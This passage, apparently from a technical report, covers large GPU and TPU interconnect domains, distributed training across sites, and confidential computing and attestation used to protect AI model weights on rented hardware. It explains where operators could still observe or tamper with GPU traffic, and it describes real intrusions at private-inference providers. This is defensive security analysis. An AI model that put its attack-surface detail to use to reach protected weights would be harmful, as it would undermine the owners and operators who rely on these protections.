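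Removing 250 kW of heat with coolant that warms by ten degrees takes about 6 litres of water per second, or 21 cubic metres of air per second. Pumps can supply that much water, but the pipes, cold plates and busbars add weight to a cabinet that already weighed about 1.4 tonnes in NVIDIA's first 72-GPU version. In an older building, floor strength may limit the number of cabinets before space does.

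### Kyber and the midplane

Kyber, NVIDIA's attempt at a denser rack, puts 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs in one cabinet and replaces the cables with a midplane, a large circuit board that compute and switch trays plug into from opposite sides. A technical analysis cited in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, a Chinese financial news report by 龙, estimates that connecting 144 GPUs with cables would take more than 20,000 of them and add over 30% to the weight. The midplane avoids these cables, but it has 78 layers, pressed together from three 26-layer boards, and its copper lines are at most 25 micrometres wide.

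On July 6, 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that problems making this board had delayed Kyber by more than 12 months, to 2028. Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, had shown the rack on stage about three months earlier. SemiAnalysis also reported that NVIDIA had cancelled a stopgap called NVL72x2, which would have joined two ordinary racks back to back with copper. Cloud companies had objected to its unusual design and the maintenance it would need. According to the report, NVIDIA had also dropped a planned version of Rubin Ultra with four compute dies, leaving a two-die version with about half the performance.

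NVIDIA denied the reported Kyber delay and said its roadmap was unchanged (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reported that suppliers in Taiwan expected little effect on NVIDIA's chip roadmap either way. About a week later, the company again said its roadmap was intact. Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin machines but, according to Shilov, didn't address the reported delay.

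NVIDIA has kept to this position since Huang's resignation in November. It said in its November 17 quarterly results that its roadmap was on track. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) lists Vera Rubin Ultra for 2027 and the next generation, Feynman, for 2028.

These statements conflict with SemiAnalysis less than they seem to, because NVIDIA could ship Rubin Ultra chips on time in 72-GPU racks even if Kyber slips. SemiAnalysis expects NVIDIA to sell more of those racks to make up the shortfall. A developer planning for 2027 should probably count on 72-GPU domains and treat 144-GPU domains as a bonus.

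Kyber will also be expensive. A Chinese technology report, 中华网's *英伟达Kyber机柜显露真容 内存总量飙升至340.4TB 造价或高达4160万美元* (2026), cites bank estimates of $41.6 million per rack, or about $289,000 per GPU.

### Joining racks with co-packaged optics

An ordinary optical module plugs into the front of a switch, so the electrical signal must first cross the circuit board. Co-packaged optics puts the optical transmitter in the same package as the switch chip, which shortens the electrical path to millimetres. In 2025 NVIDIA said this cut the power of a 1.6 Tb/s port on its scale-out switches from 30 W to 9 W. At 9 W, the port uses 5.6 picojoules per bit, not much more than copper.

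Repair is harder, though, because a fault inside the package may mean replacing the whole switch, whereas a technician can replace a plug-in module in minutes.

NVL576 would use this technology to join eight 72-GPU racks, with copper inside each rack and optics between the NVLink switches. NVIDIA planned it for 2027. SemiAnalysis expects problems with the optics to delay NVL576 or limit its volume, and thinks NVLink switches with built-in optics won't be ready until the Feynman generation. NVIDIA plans domains of 1,152 GPUs for that generation, each made from eight Kyber racks.

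The benefit of a larger domain depends on the model. In the earlier DeepSeek-V3 example, each of 64 Rubin GPUs reads about 10 GB of expert weights in every decode step, which takes 0.53 ms. With 256 GPUs, each holding one expert per layer, this takes 0.13 ms. The 0.4 ms saved is almost a quarter of the step when each GPU handles 32 conversations, but only 4% when each handles 256 conversations. Kimi K3 requires the GPUs to read more than twice as much data, so moving from 64 to 448 GPUs could save about 1.1 ms per step.

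Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation indicated that very large training runs would gain more from a fast network across the whole cluster, but 576 GPUs are only a small fraction of such a cluster.

### Google's optical circuit switches

Google connects its 64-chip TPU cubes with optical circuit switches, which tilt mirrors to send light from one fibre into another without converting it to electricity. These switches can't direct individual packets, so Google sets the mirrors before a job starts and leaves them in place while it runs.

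This suits the TPUs' torus, whose links stay fixed during a job. A 4 × 4 × 4 cube has 16 outgoing links on each of its six faces. Those 96 links need optics, but they are only a quarter of the 384 link connections on the cube's chips. The rest can stay on copper, which makes a much larger domain affordable. Ironwood, the seventh TPU generation, scales to 9,216 chips. TPU 8t, which Google announced in April 2026 for pretraining, scales to 9,600.

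The drawback of a torus is that a token may have to cross many links to reach its expert, up to 16 in a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips. Google therefore designed TPU 8i, which is meant for inference, with a different layout called Boardfly. Copper connects every chip in a group of 32 to the others, and optical circuit switches join up to 36 groups. This reduces the longest route among 1,024 active chips to seven links. SemiAnalysis regards TPU 8i as one of the products that could overtake NVIDIA in domain size while Kyber is delayed.

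### Faster Ethernet between ordinary racks

An operator can also keep the 72-GPU domain and buy more scale-out bandwidth. This works today, for any number of racks, and doesn't tie the operator to one vendor.

Delay is no longer the main objection to extending the fast network beyond one rack. Broadcom's Tomahawk Ultra, a 2025 Ethernet switch chip that uses shorter packet headers and can add numbers in the switch, forwards data in 250 nanoseconds. Crossing three such switches and 100 metres of fibre takes about 1.25 microseconds.

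To match NVLink's 1.5 TB/s in each direction, a Rubin GPU would need fifteen 800-gigabit-per-second optical modules, which would use 195 to 270 W at the GPU's end alone. A network that fast would use about as much energy as extending NVLink with plug-in optics, so operators accept lower bandwidth between racks.

Ethernet is also moving inside the rack, where AMD's Helios uses it for the scale-up domain. UALink, an open alternative to NVLink backed by AMD and others, allows up to 1,024 accelerators per domain. Finn expects the first products with UALink switches in 2027. These products will face the same limits on copper, so a domain of 1,024 accelerators would need optics too.

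### Faults in a large domain

When one GPU in a tightly coupled group fails, the others soon have to stop, because they need its results. The job then restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, and loses the work done since.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has one of the most detailed public fault records. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 GPUs, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or one for every 2,100 days of GPU operation. At that rate, a 72-GPU domain would have a fault about once a month and a 576-GPU domain about every four days. (Meta used eight-GPU servers, and newer racks may be more or less reliable.)

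Spare parts help more than these intervals suggest. Suppose each four-GPU compute tray works 99% of the time and trays fail independently.

| GPUs in the domain | Trays | Chance that all work | Spare trays for a full group 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 18 | 83% | 2 (11%) |
| 144 | 36 | 70% | 3 (8%) |
| 576 | 144 | 24% | 6 (4%) |

A large domain almost always contains at least one failed component, but it needs a smaller proportion of spare hardware than a small domain does. Keeping two trays spare in a 72-GPU rack leaves 64 GPUs in use, which is convenient for models whose number of experts is a power of two. TPU 8i has a similar margin, with 36 groups of 32 chips giving 1,152 in total, 128 more than the 1,024 that are active at once.

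Trays don't always fail independently, because they share power, coolant and the network. Rerouting deals with some shared faults. A GB300 GPU's links are spread evenly over nine switch trays, so if traffic can avoid a failed tray, the GPU keeps eight ninths of its bandwidth. Exchanges then take 12.5% longer at full load instead of stopping. A damaged midplane is worse than a damaged cable, since replacing it would take all 144 GPUs out of service. Of these designs, Google's mirrors can work around the largest failures, because they can connect a working rack in place of a failed one.

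Operators can also find weak parts early. In October 2026, NVIDIA released open-source software that stress-tests a cluster with simulated workloads before training begins.

Published availability figures mostly come from older systems. Meta spent more than 90% of the Llama 3 training period on effective training. Google's *Gemini* (2023) reports that its largest job spent 97% of its time on useful new steps, up from 85% in earlier models. Neither company used 72-GPU racks, so a buyer should ask for the availability of complete 64- or 72-GPU groups, not of single GPUs.

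### Training across buildings and cities

One site may not have enough electricity for the largest runs, so developers have a reason to split them across several sites. Whether they can depends on what data has to travel between the sites.

DeepSeek-V3's training run could be split between two sites, each with complete copies of the model. If each site combined its own gradients first, it would then have to send the other about 1.34 TB per step (671 billion gradients at two bytes each). DeepSeek's steps took 19.9 seconds, so the connection would need at least 67 GB/s (540 gigabits per second) in each direction. Two of the run's 2,048 network cards could carry that. A faster cluster would need proportionally more bandwidth, but a company with its own fibre between sites can provide it.

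Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fibre. This delay hardly matters for an exchange that happens once every 20 seconds, but it rules out splitting a layer between cities. DeepSeek-V3 needs 116 expert exchanges to generate one token, so at that distance the fibre delay alone would add 0.58 seconds per token.

Google already trained its largest Gemini model this way in 2023, across several data centres. It split the model within each group of TPUs and used data parallelism between groups. All copies still updated together at every step, so the useful batch size was limited just as it would be at a single site.

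Over ordinary internet connections, the copies have to exchange updates less often. Douillard, Feng, Rusu and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed the following method:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and trains on its own data for several hundred steps.
2. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved since the start.
3. The sites average these changes.
4. They apply the average to the starting weights, with momentum from earlier rounds, and begin again.

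Exchanging only once every 500 steps cuts the example's 540 gigabits per second to an average of about 1.1. In the team's tests, eight workers using this method matched ordinary synchronous training. But the largest model tested had only 400 million weights, and copies of a model diverge more when there are more of them or when they exchange less often.

Later runs were much larger. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens, using up to 14 eight-GPU servers at a time across three continents. The GPUs spent 83 to 96% of the time computing. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a run over the internet, open to anyone, that trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that is about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but only about a fortieth of GPT-4's training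 run.

Memory also limits how widely a run can spread, because in DiLoCo's basic form every site must hold the whole model. Training a model the size of Kimi K3 this way requires nearly a hundred accelerators per site. A frontier developer could not use this method to divide a run among thousands of single servers, but could divide it among many sites of a few racks each, which matters for rules based on detecting large data centres.

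## How confidential computing works on accelerators

Dividing a model among many sites often means running it on machines that other companies own. Confidential computing is meant to make this safe by processing the weights where the machine's operator can't read them. An NVIDIA server has two such places, a confidential virtual machine on the host processor and a protected region of the GPU's memory. In most servers, data travels between them over PCIe, where the operator can observe all the traffic.

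NVIDIA keeps much of the design secret. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by adding monitoring code to the open parts of NVIDIA's driver and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. They tested an H100, which belongs to Hopper, the first NVIDIA generation with confidential computing. They assume an attacker who controls the host's operating system, firmware and hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines), and who can read or alter traffic on PCIe. Confidential computing doesn't try to stop such an attacker from switching the machine off.

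### Starting the virtual machine

Suppose a developer has stored encrypted weight files on the operator's disks. The operator's hypervisor starts a confidential virtual machine using a processor feature, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor creates a temporary key for this virtual machine. Circuits in the processor's memory controller encrypt everything the virtual machine writes to its private memory and decrypt it when the virtual machine reads it, so an administrator who reads the memory chips finds only ciphertext.

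Disks and network cards are outside this protection and can't read the private memory. The virtual machine therefore sets aside some unprotected pages for them and sends only encrypted data through those pages. The weight files arrive this way, but the virtual machine can't read them until the developer releases the key.

### Starting the GPU in protected mode

The operator turns on protected mode by changing a setting stored on the GPU board and resetting the GPU. The reset locks the GPU's memory until firmware has erased it, so the new tenant can't read the previous tenant's data.

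Several small processors inside the GPU then start in sequence. The Foundation Security Processor checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU. The Secure Processor (SEC2) verifies commands and erases memory. All run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver delivers some of this firmware through memory the operator could alter, but altered firmware would fail the signature check.

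It is unclear exactly how the Foundation Security Processor and SEC2 divide the work. According to an NVIDIA talk, the Foundation Security Processor sets up protected mode, but according to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 does. This makes little difference to tenants, who have to trust both.

The GPU also raises a firewall against the host, which can normally use PCIe to read and change the GPU's memory and its control registers, the small storage cells that hold its settings. Gu and colleagues read the H100's entire 16 MB register range, four bytes at a time. With protection on, 99.78% of the 4.2 million reads returned zero, and 1,042 returned some other value. NVIDIA leaves some registers open so that the operator can manage the GPU, but it doesn't document what they all do, so outsiders can't tell whether the 1,042 are harmless.

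Protected mode also disables the hardware debugging port and the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. Technicians can still check the card's general health remotely through the server's management controller.

### Agreeing on keys

The machine holds no readable weights yet. Before any can move, the driver in the virtual machine and the GPU System Processor need a shared secret that the operator doesn't know. They create it with a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which each side picks a secret number and sends the other a value computed from it. Each side then combines its own number with the value it received to get the shared secret. An eavesdropper who sees only the two values can't feasibly compute it. The messages follow SPDM, an industry standard for identifying devices and setting up keys.

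On the H100, both sides derive 44 keys from this secret. Six protect traffic with the GPU System Processor and six protect traffic with SEC2. The other 32 belong to eight copy engines, the circuits that move data in and out of the GPU. Each copy engine has one pair of keys for applications and another for the driver, and each pair has one key for incoming data and one for outgoing data.

The GPU signs a report on its identity and firmware, because a key exchange alone doesn't prove which device is at the other end. The virtual machine checks this report before it lets programs use the GPU. Once the developer is satisfied with the evidence from both the processor and the GPU, it gives the virtual machine the key to the weight files. The GPU never needs this key.

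### From the disk to the GPU

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, and the virtual machine can't write directly into the GPU's protected region. They exchange data through staging buffers, which NVIDIA calls bounce buffers. These are areas of ordinary memory that both sides can use and the operator can read. Loading the weights takes five steps:

1. The virtual machine decrypts part of a weight file with the developer's key. The weights are now readable in its private memory, where any program with enough privileges inside the virtual machine can reach them. The operator can't, unless it defeats the processor's protection.
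2. The driver encrypts the same data again with a copy engine's key, adds an authentication tag, and puts the result in a staging buffer. The operator can copy or change it but can't read it.
3. The copy engine fetches the data over PCIe. Someone with a probe on the connection sees the same ciphertext.
4. The copy engine checks the tag. If the data is intact, it decrypts the weights into the protected region of GPU memory, which creates a second readable copy. If someone has changed the data, the transfer fails.
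5. The GPU's cores read the weights from its memory and compute with them. Results return to the virtual machine through the same kind of buffer, encrypted with a different key.

The cipher is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. Both sides count the messages and use the count when encrypting each one, so identical data encrypts differently each time, and an old message fails authentication if an attacker resends it.

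Encrypted transfers are split into small pieces. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) counted 17,505 decryption calls for 8.25 GiB transferred from a B200, or about 517 KB per call. Loading Kimi K3's 1.56 TB in pieces of that size would take about three million calls.

Because the weights pass through the virtual machine unencrypted, an attacker who breaks into it can steal them without attacking the GPU. The virtual machine also holds the GPU's session keys and has full control over the GPU. A developer therefore depends on Intel's or AMD's protection as much as on NVIDIA's, and needs to keep the software inside the virtual machine small and well checked.

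### What the operator can still see

Commands, error reports and other data also cross the staging buffers. Gu and colleagues identified six kinds of traffic and examined how well each was protected.

| Traffic | What they found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Contents encrypted; the operator can read and change the headers and queue positions |
| Memory transfers through the same processor | Contents encrypted; timing can hint at the size of a transfer |
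| Reports of memory errors | Contents encrypted; the operator can see when a new report arrives |
| Automatic movement of memory pages between CPU and GPU | Contents encrypted; some set-up queues are exposed, but their commands carry signatures |
| Commands to erase memory | Signed but readable; the operator can change the completion signals |
| Application data and code | Unknown, because NVIDIA's software is closed |

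The first five rows mostly expose activity, such as how often the driver sends commands. Changing queue positions is more serious because an attacker might use it to repeat, drop or reorder commands without being able to read them. The completion signals are open to tampering because SEC2 can decrypt data but can't encrypt it.

The last row matters most because it includes the weights. The team saw CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system for GPUs, request the copy engines' keys and call encryption functions, which fits the steps described above and NVIDIA's own account. But the team couldn't follow the data all the way to the GPU, so outsiders have confirmed less about this traffic than about the rest.

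Many of the gaps arose because NVIDIA added protection to older software that had many separate ways of moving data, so its engineers had to find and fix each one. The team reported all its findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the headers and queue data as well.

### Why the GPU's memory isn't encrypted

The weights are in plaintext inside the GPU. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the cores run unencrypted code on unencrypted data, and the HBM isn't encrypted either. Access control protects the memory instead. Most of the GPU's memory is in the protected region, which the firewall stops the host and other GPUs from reading. Once a computing core has used protected data, the hardware blocks that core from accessing any memory outside the region. A copy engine can move data out of the region, but only after encrypting it.

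Leaving HBM unencrypted keeps computation fast, because the cores read weights from memory as they do in normal mode. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured large matrix multiplications on a B300 at 99.8% of normal speed. Encrypting HBM would put a cipher in the path of every read. CPUs do this for confidential virtual machines, but their memory has much lower bandwidth. A Vera CPU's memory runs at up to 1.2 TB/s, compared with 19.2 TB/s for a Rubin GPU under NVIDIA's revised specifications.

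A server's main memory usually sits on separate modules, where an attacker can insert a probe between a module and its socket. HBM sits in the same package as the GPU, and NVIDIA considers it safe from common probing tools. Someone who can open the package without destroying it might still read the weights, and NVIDIA does not claim to protect against such attacks.

Sources disagree on whether Blackwell encrypts GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid describe weights as encrypted even there, while Yin and Wang say that a firewall protects the memory without encryption. NVIDIA's explicit statement is about the H100, and normal computing speed doesn't settle the question, since a fast enough cipher would cause little noticeable slowdown. Yin and Wang's account is more likely because it matches both NVIDIA's earlier design and the architecture that Gu and colleagues describe. The safer assumption for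 developers is that Blackwell's HBM holds plaintext.

When the tenant leaves, the GPU destroys the session keys and erases its memory before anyone else can use it.

### Hopper: one GPU or the whole server

Hopper's first confidential mode gave each virtual machine a single GPU. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so frontier models don't fit in this mode.

In NVIDIA's 2023 design for transfers between GPUs, the sending GPU would encrypt data into an unprotected part of its memory, and the receiving GPU would copy and decrypt it. NVIDIA later released a different arrangement called Protected PCIe, which gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four NVLink switches between them. NVIDIA removed the NVLink encryption to improve performance.

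Protected PCIe therefore keeps other tenants out by giving one tenant everything on the network. The PCIe traffic is still encrypted, but the NVLink traffic isn't, so someone who tapped the NVLink connections could read whatever the GPUs exchange. That would be activations with tensor parallelism, and weights with fully sharded data parallelism, because the GPUs then reassemble every layer over the network.

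### Blackwell: encrypted NVLink and partitions

Blackwell GPUs have circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to the link's full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. Software support came later. Another user in the thread first found that NVLink didn't appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs, then later reported working eight-GPU B200 systems with driver version 590.

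*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) gives eight GPUs as the maximum for one confidential virtual machine. An operator can also divide an eight-GPU server among several tenants. On the B300 server that Yin and Wang tested, the management software offered 15 partitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four, four with two, and eight with one. A customer who needs three GPUs therefore has to rent four. Activating a partition took 10 to 20 seconds.

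The team ran two confidential tenants side by side, each with two GPUs, and each could see only its own GPUs. GPUs in a two-GPU partition exchanged data at 510 GB/s. Virtual machines with four GPUs started and reported healthy links, but the team didn't run computations on them, and a software bug stopped the eight-GPU test. Asad and Grunseid did train and serve models on all eight GPUs of a B200 server in confidential mode.

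Neither team tested whether NVLink encryption resists an attack. Yin and Wang relied on the driver's report that encryption was on, and Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection worked and measured its overhead. These outside tests show that protected multi-GPU computing works, but they are not evidence that the encryption is sound.

Tenants also can't verify Fabric Manager, the operator-run program that sets up the partitions and the switches' routes, or the routes themselves. They can verify the GPUs and see that their links are healthy. Encryption should keep misrouted data unreadable, but tenants still have to trust the operator to keep the partitions apart. Tenants with a single GPU and no NVLink don't have this problem.

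Eight GPUs are enough for some frontier models. Kimi K3 barely fits on eight B300s, but on B200s, which have less memory, the developer would have to split it between two confidential virtual machines. If the network cards are outside the protected areas, data moving between the servers has to leave the GPU encrypted, pass through the virtual machine, and be encrypted again for the network.

### The missing protection in Grace racks

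The Blackwell systems described so far have Intel processors, but the 72-GPU GB200 and GB300 racks use the Grace CPU, for which NVIDIA lists no confidential computing support. The GPU's protection depends on a confidential virtual machine that holds the keys and controls the driver. Without one, the operator can read the weights in CPU memory before they reach the GPU. The operator can also read the session keys, so encrypting the traffic between CPU and GPU wouldn't protect the weights.

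Some sources suggest otherwise. Supermicro's *Secure AI*, a marketing page, advertises confidential computing for both its eight-GPU B300 servers and the GB300 rack. In *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, another NVIDIA forum thread, a user asked whether all chips combining Grace and Blackwell lack the feature and was told that only the small GB10 lacks it. Neither source explains what would protect the CPU's memory, so NVIDIA's processor table is better evidence. A customer who is offered a confidential GB300 rack should ask for signed evidence from the CPU as well as the GPUs.

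If NVIDIA's table is right, developers using Blackwell have to choose between a 72-GPU domain and hardware protection from the operator. Confidential mode protects groups of at most eight GPUs, so it can't support the 64-way expert parallelism that makes those racks fast. Developers who rent a Grace rack can still encrypt stored files and network traffic and restrict the operator's staff by contract, but they have to trust the operator while the model runs.

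### Vera Rubin: a whole rack

The Vera CPU removes this obstacle by supporting confidential virtual machines. The rack-wide trusted environment advertised in NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* combines a protocol for trusting devices with encryption on PCIe, the CPU–GPU link and NVLink.

The protocol is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, or TDISP. It lets a confidential virtual machine accept a device into its protected area, which works roughly as follows:

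1. A trusted component on the CPU contacts a trusted component on the device over SPDM. It obtains the device's identity and signed measurements of its firmware.
2. The two set up keys for the connection, and the device locks its configuration so that the host can't change it unnoticed.
3. The virtual machine examines the evidence and decides whether to accept the device.
4. If it accepts, the CPU lets the device read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. Hardware on the CPU continues to block devices that the virtual machine hasn't accepted.

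PCIe's Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protects data as it crosses the link. Circuits at each end encrypt every packet and detect changes, so someone with a probe can't read the traffic or alter it undetected. IDE works alongside TDISP, which decides which device may access the memory.

This removes the need for staging buffers. The driver no longer has to encrypt each piece of data in software, and it can't leave a header or queue position exposed by mistake, because the link encrypts everything. Most of the leaks that Gu and colleagues found on the H100 should therefore disappear. (An observer could still see when data moves, and roughly how much.)

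The drawback of TDISP is that the virtual machine has to trust the GPU more. A GPU with malicious firmware can access the virtual machine's private memory, which staging buffers would prevent, so checking the GPU's firmware before accepting it becomes more important.

NVIDIA also announced TDISP support in Blackwell GPUs, and Intel and AMD support it on the CPU side with features called TDX Connect and SEV-TIO. But every component in the chain has to support it, including any PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's 590 driver still supported only staging buffers on Blackwell, and that Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption in February 2026.

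In the Vera Rubin rack, the CPU and GPU communicate mainly over NVLink-C2C, a dedicated link that NVIDIA says encrypts its traffic in hardware. Software encryption couldn't easily keep up with the link. Asad and Grunseid found that one core of their Intel processor can encrypt about 13.9 GB/s. Encrypting the link's full 0.9 TB/s in one direction would take about 65 such cores, and a Vera CPU has 88 cores.

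The network cards have their own circuits for encrypting data that leaves the rack. Connections between racks need more care from the developer, because the NVLink domain ends at the rack and each connection needs its own keys and checks.

VentureBeat called Vera Rubin the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink, but it was reporting NVIDIA's announcement. The independent Rubin results described earlier measured speed and power. They don't verify NVIDIA's claims that the rack-wide environment keeps an operator out, that all four kinds of protection work together, and that speed stays close to normal with protection on. Results from Hopper and Blackwell make these claims plausible, since NVIDIA has already shipped parts of the design, but TDISP and the encrypted CPU link replace the path that outsiders have studied most.

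| System | Largest protected unit | CPU–GPU traffic | NVLink traffic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | 1 GPU | Encrypted in staging buffers | Not used | Independent study of an H100 |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | Encrypted in staging buffers | Unencrypted | NVIDIA's documents |
| Blackwell, eight-GPU servers | Partitions of 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs | Encrypted in staging buffers | Encrypted | NVIDIA's documents and independent performance tests |
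| GB200 and GB300 racks | None, by NVIDIA's processor table | No confidential virtual machine | No confidential virtual machine | NVIDIA's table; some sources conflict |
| Vera Rubin rack | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Encrypted by the link | Encrypted | NVIDIA's claims |

### Functions lost in protected mode

Most CUDA programs run unchanged in protected mode, but some functions are missing or work differently. Nsight Systems, NVIDIA's standard profiler, can't trace GPU activity, because detailed timing records could leak information about the data. Asad and Grunseid found that CUDA's event timers can return negative durations, so software that times several versions of a routine to find the fastest may choose a slower one.

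NVIDIA provides a development mode that keeps the encryption but re-enables the performance counters. The GPU's signed report shows whether this mode is on, so a developer can refuse to send real weights to a machine running in it.

Programs normally speed up transfers by letting the GPU read selected CPU memory directly, but protected mode on Hopper doesn't allow this. One common function for it, cudaHostRegister, returns an error, and others still work but use slower encrypted transfers. According to NVIDIA, programs can't pass references to GPU memory outside the protected area. Protected mode also limits the number of separate CUDA contexts, the environments in which programs use the GPU, because each needs some of the GPU's secure copy channels.

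The driver has to stay loaded even when no program is running. If it unloads, the session keys are lost, and the GPU won't set up new ones until a reset has erased its memory. An operator who lets the driver unload during an idle period may therefore have to load a large model again. On a B200, the driver reserves 700 MB of GPU memory, about 0.4% of the usable total.

In confidential mode, Blackwell blocks multicast, in which an NVLink switch sends one GPU's data to several others. This may be the most important loss for large models, and routines that depend on multicast need a slower replacement. Addition inside the switch has a similar problem, since the switch must decrypt encrypted numbers before adding them. NVIDIA advertises both NVLink encryption and in-switch addition for Vera Rubin. A buyer who plans to use tensor parallelism should ask whether the rack can do both at once.

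### AMD, Intel, Google, Amazon and Huawei

NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers depend on confidential virtual machines supplied by AMD and Intel, but the underlying technologies, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect only the CPU and its memory. An AMD Instinct or Intel Gaudi accelerator used alongside one of these CPUs needs its own memory firewall, device keys and signed reports. A buyer should ask for these by name, because "confidential computing" on a server's specification sheet may refer only to the CPU. Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO use open standards, so they could extend protection to any maker's accelerator that implements the device side of those standards.

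Google and Amazon also operate the machines that contain their accelerators. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, a service that uses TPUs to run Gemini models on personal data. Google says that even it can't read that data. The service protects Google's users, not the secret weights of an outside developer renting a TPU.

Amazon's Trainium servers use its Nitro System, in which separate cards handle storage and networking and a small hypervisor isolates customers. Amazon says that its staff cannot log in to these hosts or read customers' memory. Amazon builds this restriction into its own machines, so customers have to trust its hardware and firmware. When Amazon rents out NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, by contrast, NVIDIA signs the evidence about the accelerator.

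In 2024, researchers at Huawei described Ascend-CC, which encrypts models and data for the company's Ascend chips and, unlike NVIDIA's design, doesn't require a trusted host. Unencrypted weights would exist only on the accelerator, so an attacker who broke the CPU's protection would gain much less. Ascend-CC was a research prototype, so a customer would need evidence that a commercial Ascend system includes it.

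## Verifying a machine before giving it the weights

A developer who rents a confidential machine never sees it, so an operator who wanted the weights could start an ordinary virtual machine and call it confidential. Attestation lets the developer check the machine before sending anything secret. The developer, or someone the developer trusts, runs a key server that checks the hardware's signed evidence and releases the key to the encrypted weight files only if the evidence passes.

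### From the challenge to the key

The steps below combine Nertney's account of attestation on NVIDIA's H100 with the key release described in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

1. The key server sends the machine a fresh random number, called a nonce. The machine has to include it in its signed evidence, so it can't resend an old report from before someone tampered with it.
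2. The confidential virtual machine collects a signed report from the CPU and one from each GPU. The reports list settings, firmware versions and measurements. A measurement is a hash, a short number computed from a piece of software. Any change to the software gives a different hash.
3. The key server checks the signatures. Each H100 has its own private key, which vouches for a second key that signs the reports. A chain of certificates links both to NVIDIA's root certificate, and the key server makes sure that NVIDIA hasn't revoked any of them. AMD's or Intel's certificates do the same for the CPU.
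4. The key server compares the measurements with approved values. The chipmakers supply these for their own firmware and drivers, and the developer computes them for its own software.
5. The key server applies the developer's policy. This catches genuine machines that are still unsuitable, for example because their firmware is out of date or a GPU is in development mode.
6. If everything passes, the key server releases the key. The virtual machine has created a temporary key pair and put the public half in the CPU's signed report. The key server encrypts the weight key with that public half, so only this virtual machine can read it.
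7. The key server repeats the check after a restart, a GPU reset or a software update, and whenever a maker revokes a certificate.

The key server should generate the nonce itself. NVIDIA's attestation service stores each nonce for 24 hours and rejects a repeat from the same GPU, but each server in the service keeps its own list, so a repeat sent to a different server could be accepted. The key server can catch such a repeat by comparing the returned nonce with the one it has just generated.

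Repeating the check can't undo a mistaken release of the key. The key server can refuse to release it again, but a machine that has already decrypted the weights still has them.

### A machine that passes and one that fails

Suppose a developer wants to run a model on two rented servers with eight B300 GPUs each. The values in the table are invented.

| Check | Policy | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|---|
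| Nonce | Same as the one sent | Same | Same |
| Signatures | Valid, with no revoked certificates | Valid | Valid |
| CPU firmware | Version 12 or later | 13 | 13 |
| GPU firmware and driver | On the approved list | Listed | Listed |
| GPUs in full protected mode | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Hash of the virtual machine's software | 9c41… | 9c41… | e07b… |
| Decision | | Release the key | Refuse |

On server B, a technician has added a monitoring program to the virtual machine. Every signature is genuine, so a key server that checked only signatures would have released the key. The hash shows that the software has changed but not how, so the key server can't distinguish a harmless tool from one that copies weights. The developer can inspect the new software, add its hash to the approved list and start again with a new nonce.

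jer and extro (2026), in *confidential processing*, describe a working check of this kind from the user's side. Their journal app can send text, images or audio to a model on a confidential machine in Microsoft's cloud. Before it does, it verifies AMD's signature on the processor's report, the GPU's evidence, and a fresh statement of what the machine booted from its virtual trusted platform module (TPM), a component that records each stage of start-up. It also refuses processor firmware below a minimum version. If any check fails, the app sends nothing and doesn't fall back to a less secure service. Such a fallback would defeat the purpose, since an attacker could trigger it by making the check fail.

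### What valid evidence proves

Valid evidence shows that a genuine chip signed the attestation report, that its protective settings were on, and which software it had loaded. It doesn't show that the software is safe. It also doesn't show where the chip is, because a chip signs the same way in any building.

In November 2026, an attacker ran malicious code inside a protected machine at NEAR AI, which sells private inference. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) traces the attack to SGLang, the open-source program that served the models. SGLang has an administrative function that can turn incoming data into running code. NEAR AI had set no password for it, and a bug in the company's own proxy let an outside request reach it. Attestation could correctly identify this software even though it was vulnerable. Measurements taken at start-up also don't change when an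 attacker injects code later.

A machine can also run with its protection switched off if nobody checks. Attackers breached a server at Phala, the company where Yin and Wang work, while it was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Phala's customers would have needed a check that rejects machines in this mode, like the check for development mode in the example.

### Binding the evidence together

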